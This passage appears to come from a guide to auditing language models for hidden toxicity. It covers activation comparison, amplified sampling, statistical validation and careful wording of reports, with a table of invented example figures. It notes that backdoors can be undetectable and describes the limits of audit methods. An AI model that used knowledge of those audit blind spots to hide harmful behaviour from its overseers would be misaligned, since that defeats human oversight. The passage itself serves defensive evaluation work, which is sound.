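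Internal comparison makes more sense when outputs look clean but the auditor has some other reason for suspicion, such as training data from the same source as a known toxic model's. The auditor should treat a flag as a reason to search for prompts that produce abuse. Any abusive replies found this way are stronger evidence than the internal resemblance that prompted the search.

### Wording the report

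An audit report should describe the test and its result without turning them into a claim about the whole model. The examples below use invented numbers:

| Evidence | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier scored the model's replies | "Version 2 of the classifier marked 0.3% of replies to these 2,000 prompts as toxic." | "The model is not toxic." |
| Resemblance was above the threshold | "The model exceeded a threshold that flagged 27 of 30 toxic and 3 of 30 harmless models in validation." | "There is a 90% chance that the model is toxic." |
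| Resemblance was below the threshold | "We found no marked resemblance to these toxic models at the layers and on the prompts we tested." | "No toxic mechanism is present." |
| Swaps worked in both directions and passed the controls | "On these prompts, each model can use the other's activity at layer 14 to produce abuse." | "The models were trained on the same data." |
| Amplified sampling produced abuse | "Exaggerating the effect of fine-tuning brings out abusive replies." | "One reply in 30 is abusive." |
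| An adapter reported a behaviour | "The adapter reported insults, and we then observed them in 12 of 100 ordinary conversations." | "The model has confessed to insulting users." |

Claiming 90% confuses the detection rate with the probability that a flagged model is toxic. An auditor can avoid this error by reporting that probability for several plausible shares of toxic models. For example, it is 16% if one model in 50 is toxic and 50% if one in ten is.

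"No toxic mechanism is present" is a claim about every mechanism, layer and prompt, including kinds of toxicity that none of the reference models has. More testing cannot fully establish this claim because, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, backdoors can in principle be undetectable. The auditor can instead create copies of the parent model that are toxic in several known ways, run the same procedure on them and report how many it detects, so that readers can judge what the audit would probably have found.

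*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) argues that descriptions of changed behaviour are unreliable without statistical validation, because the changes are often subtle and false positives are a serious concern. An auditor who reports 20 differences between models should also report how many reappeared on new prompts and how many differences the same method would find between two harmless fine-tunes.

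The report should also identify the exact checkpoint, because a clean result does not apply to a version with further training. Hawkins and colleagues found that even training on harmless data can make a model more toxic.
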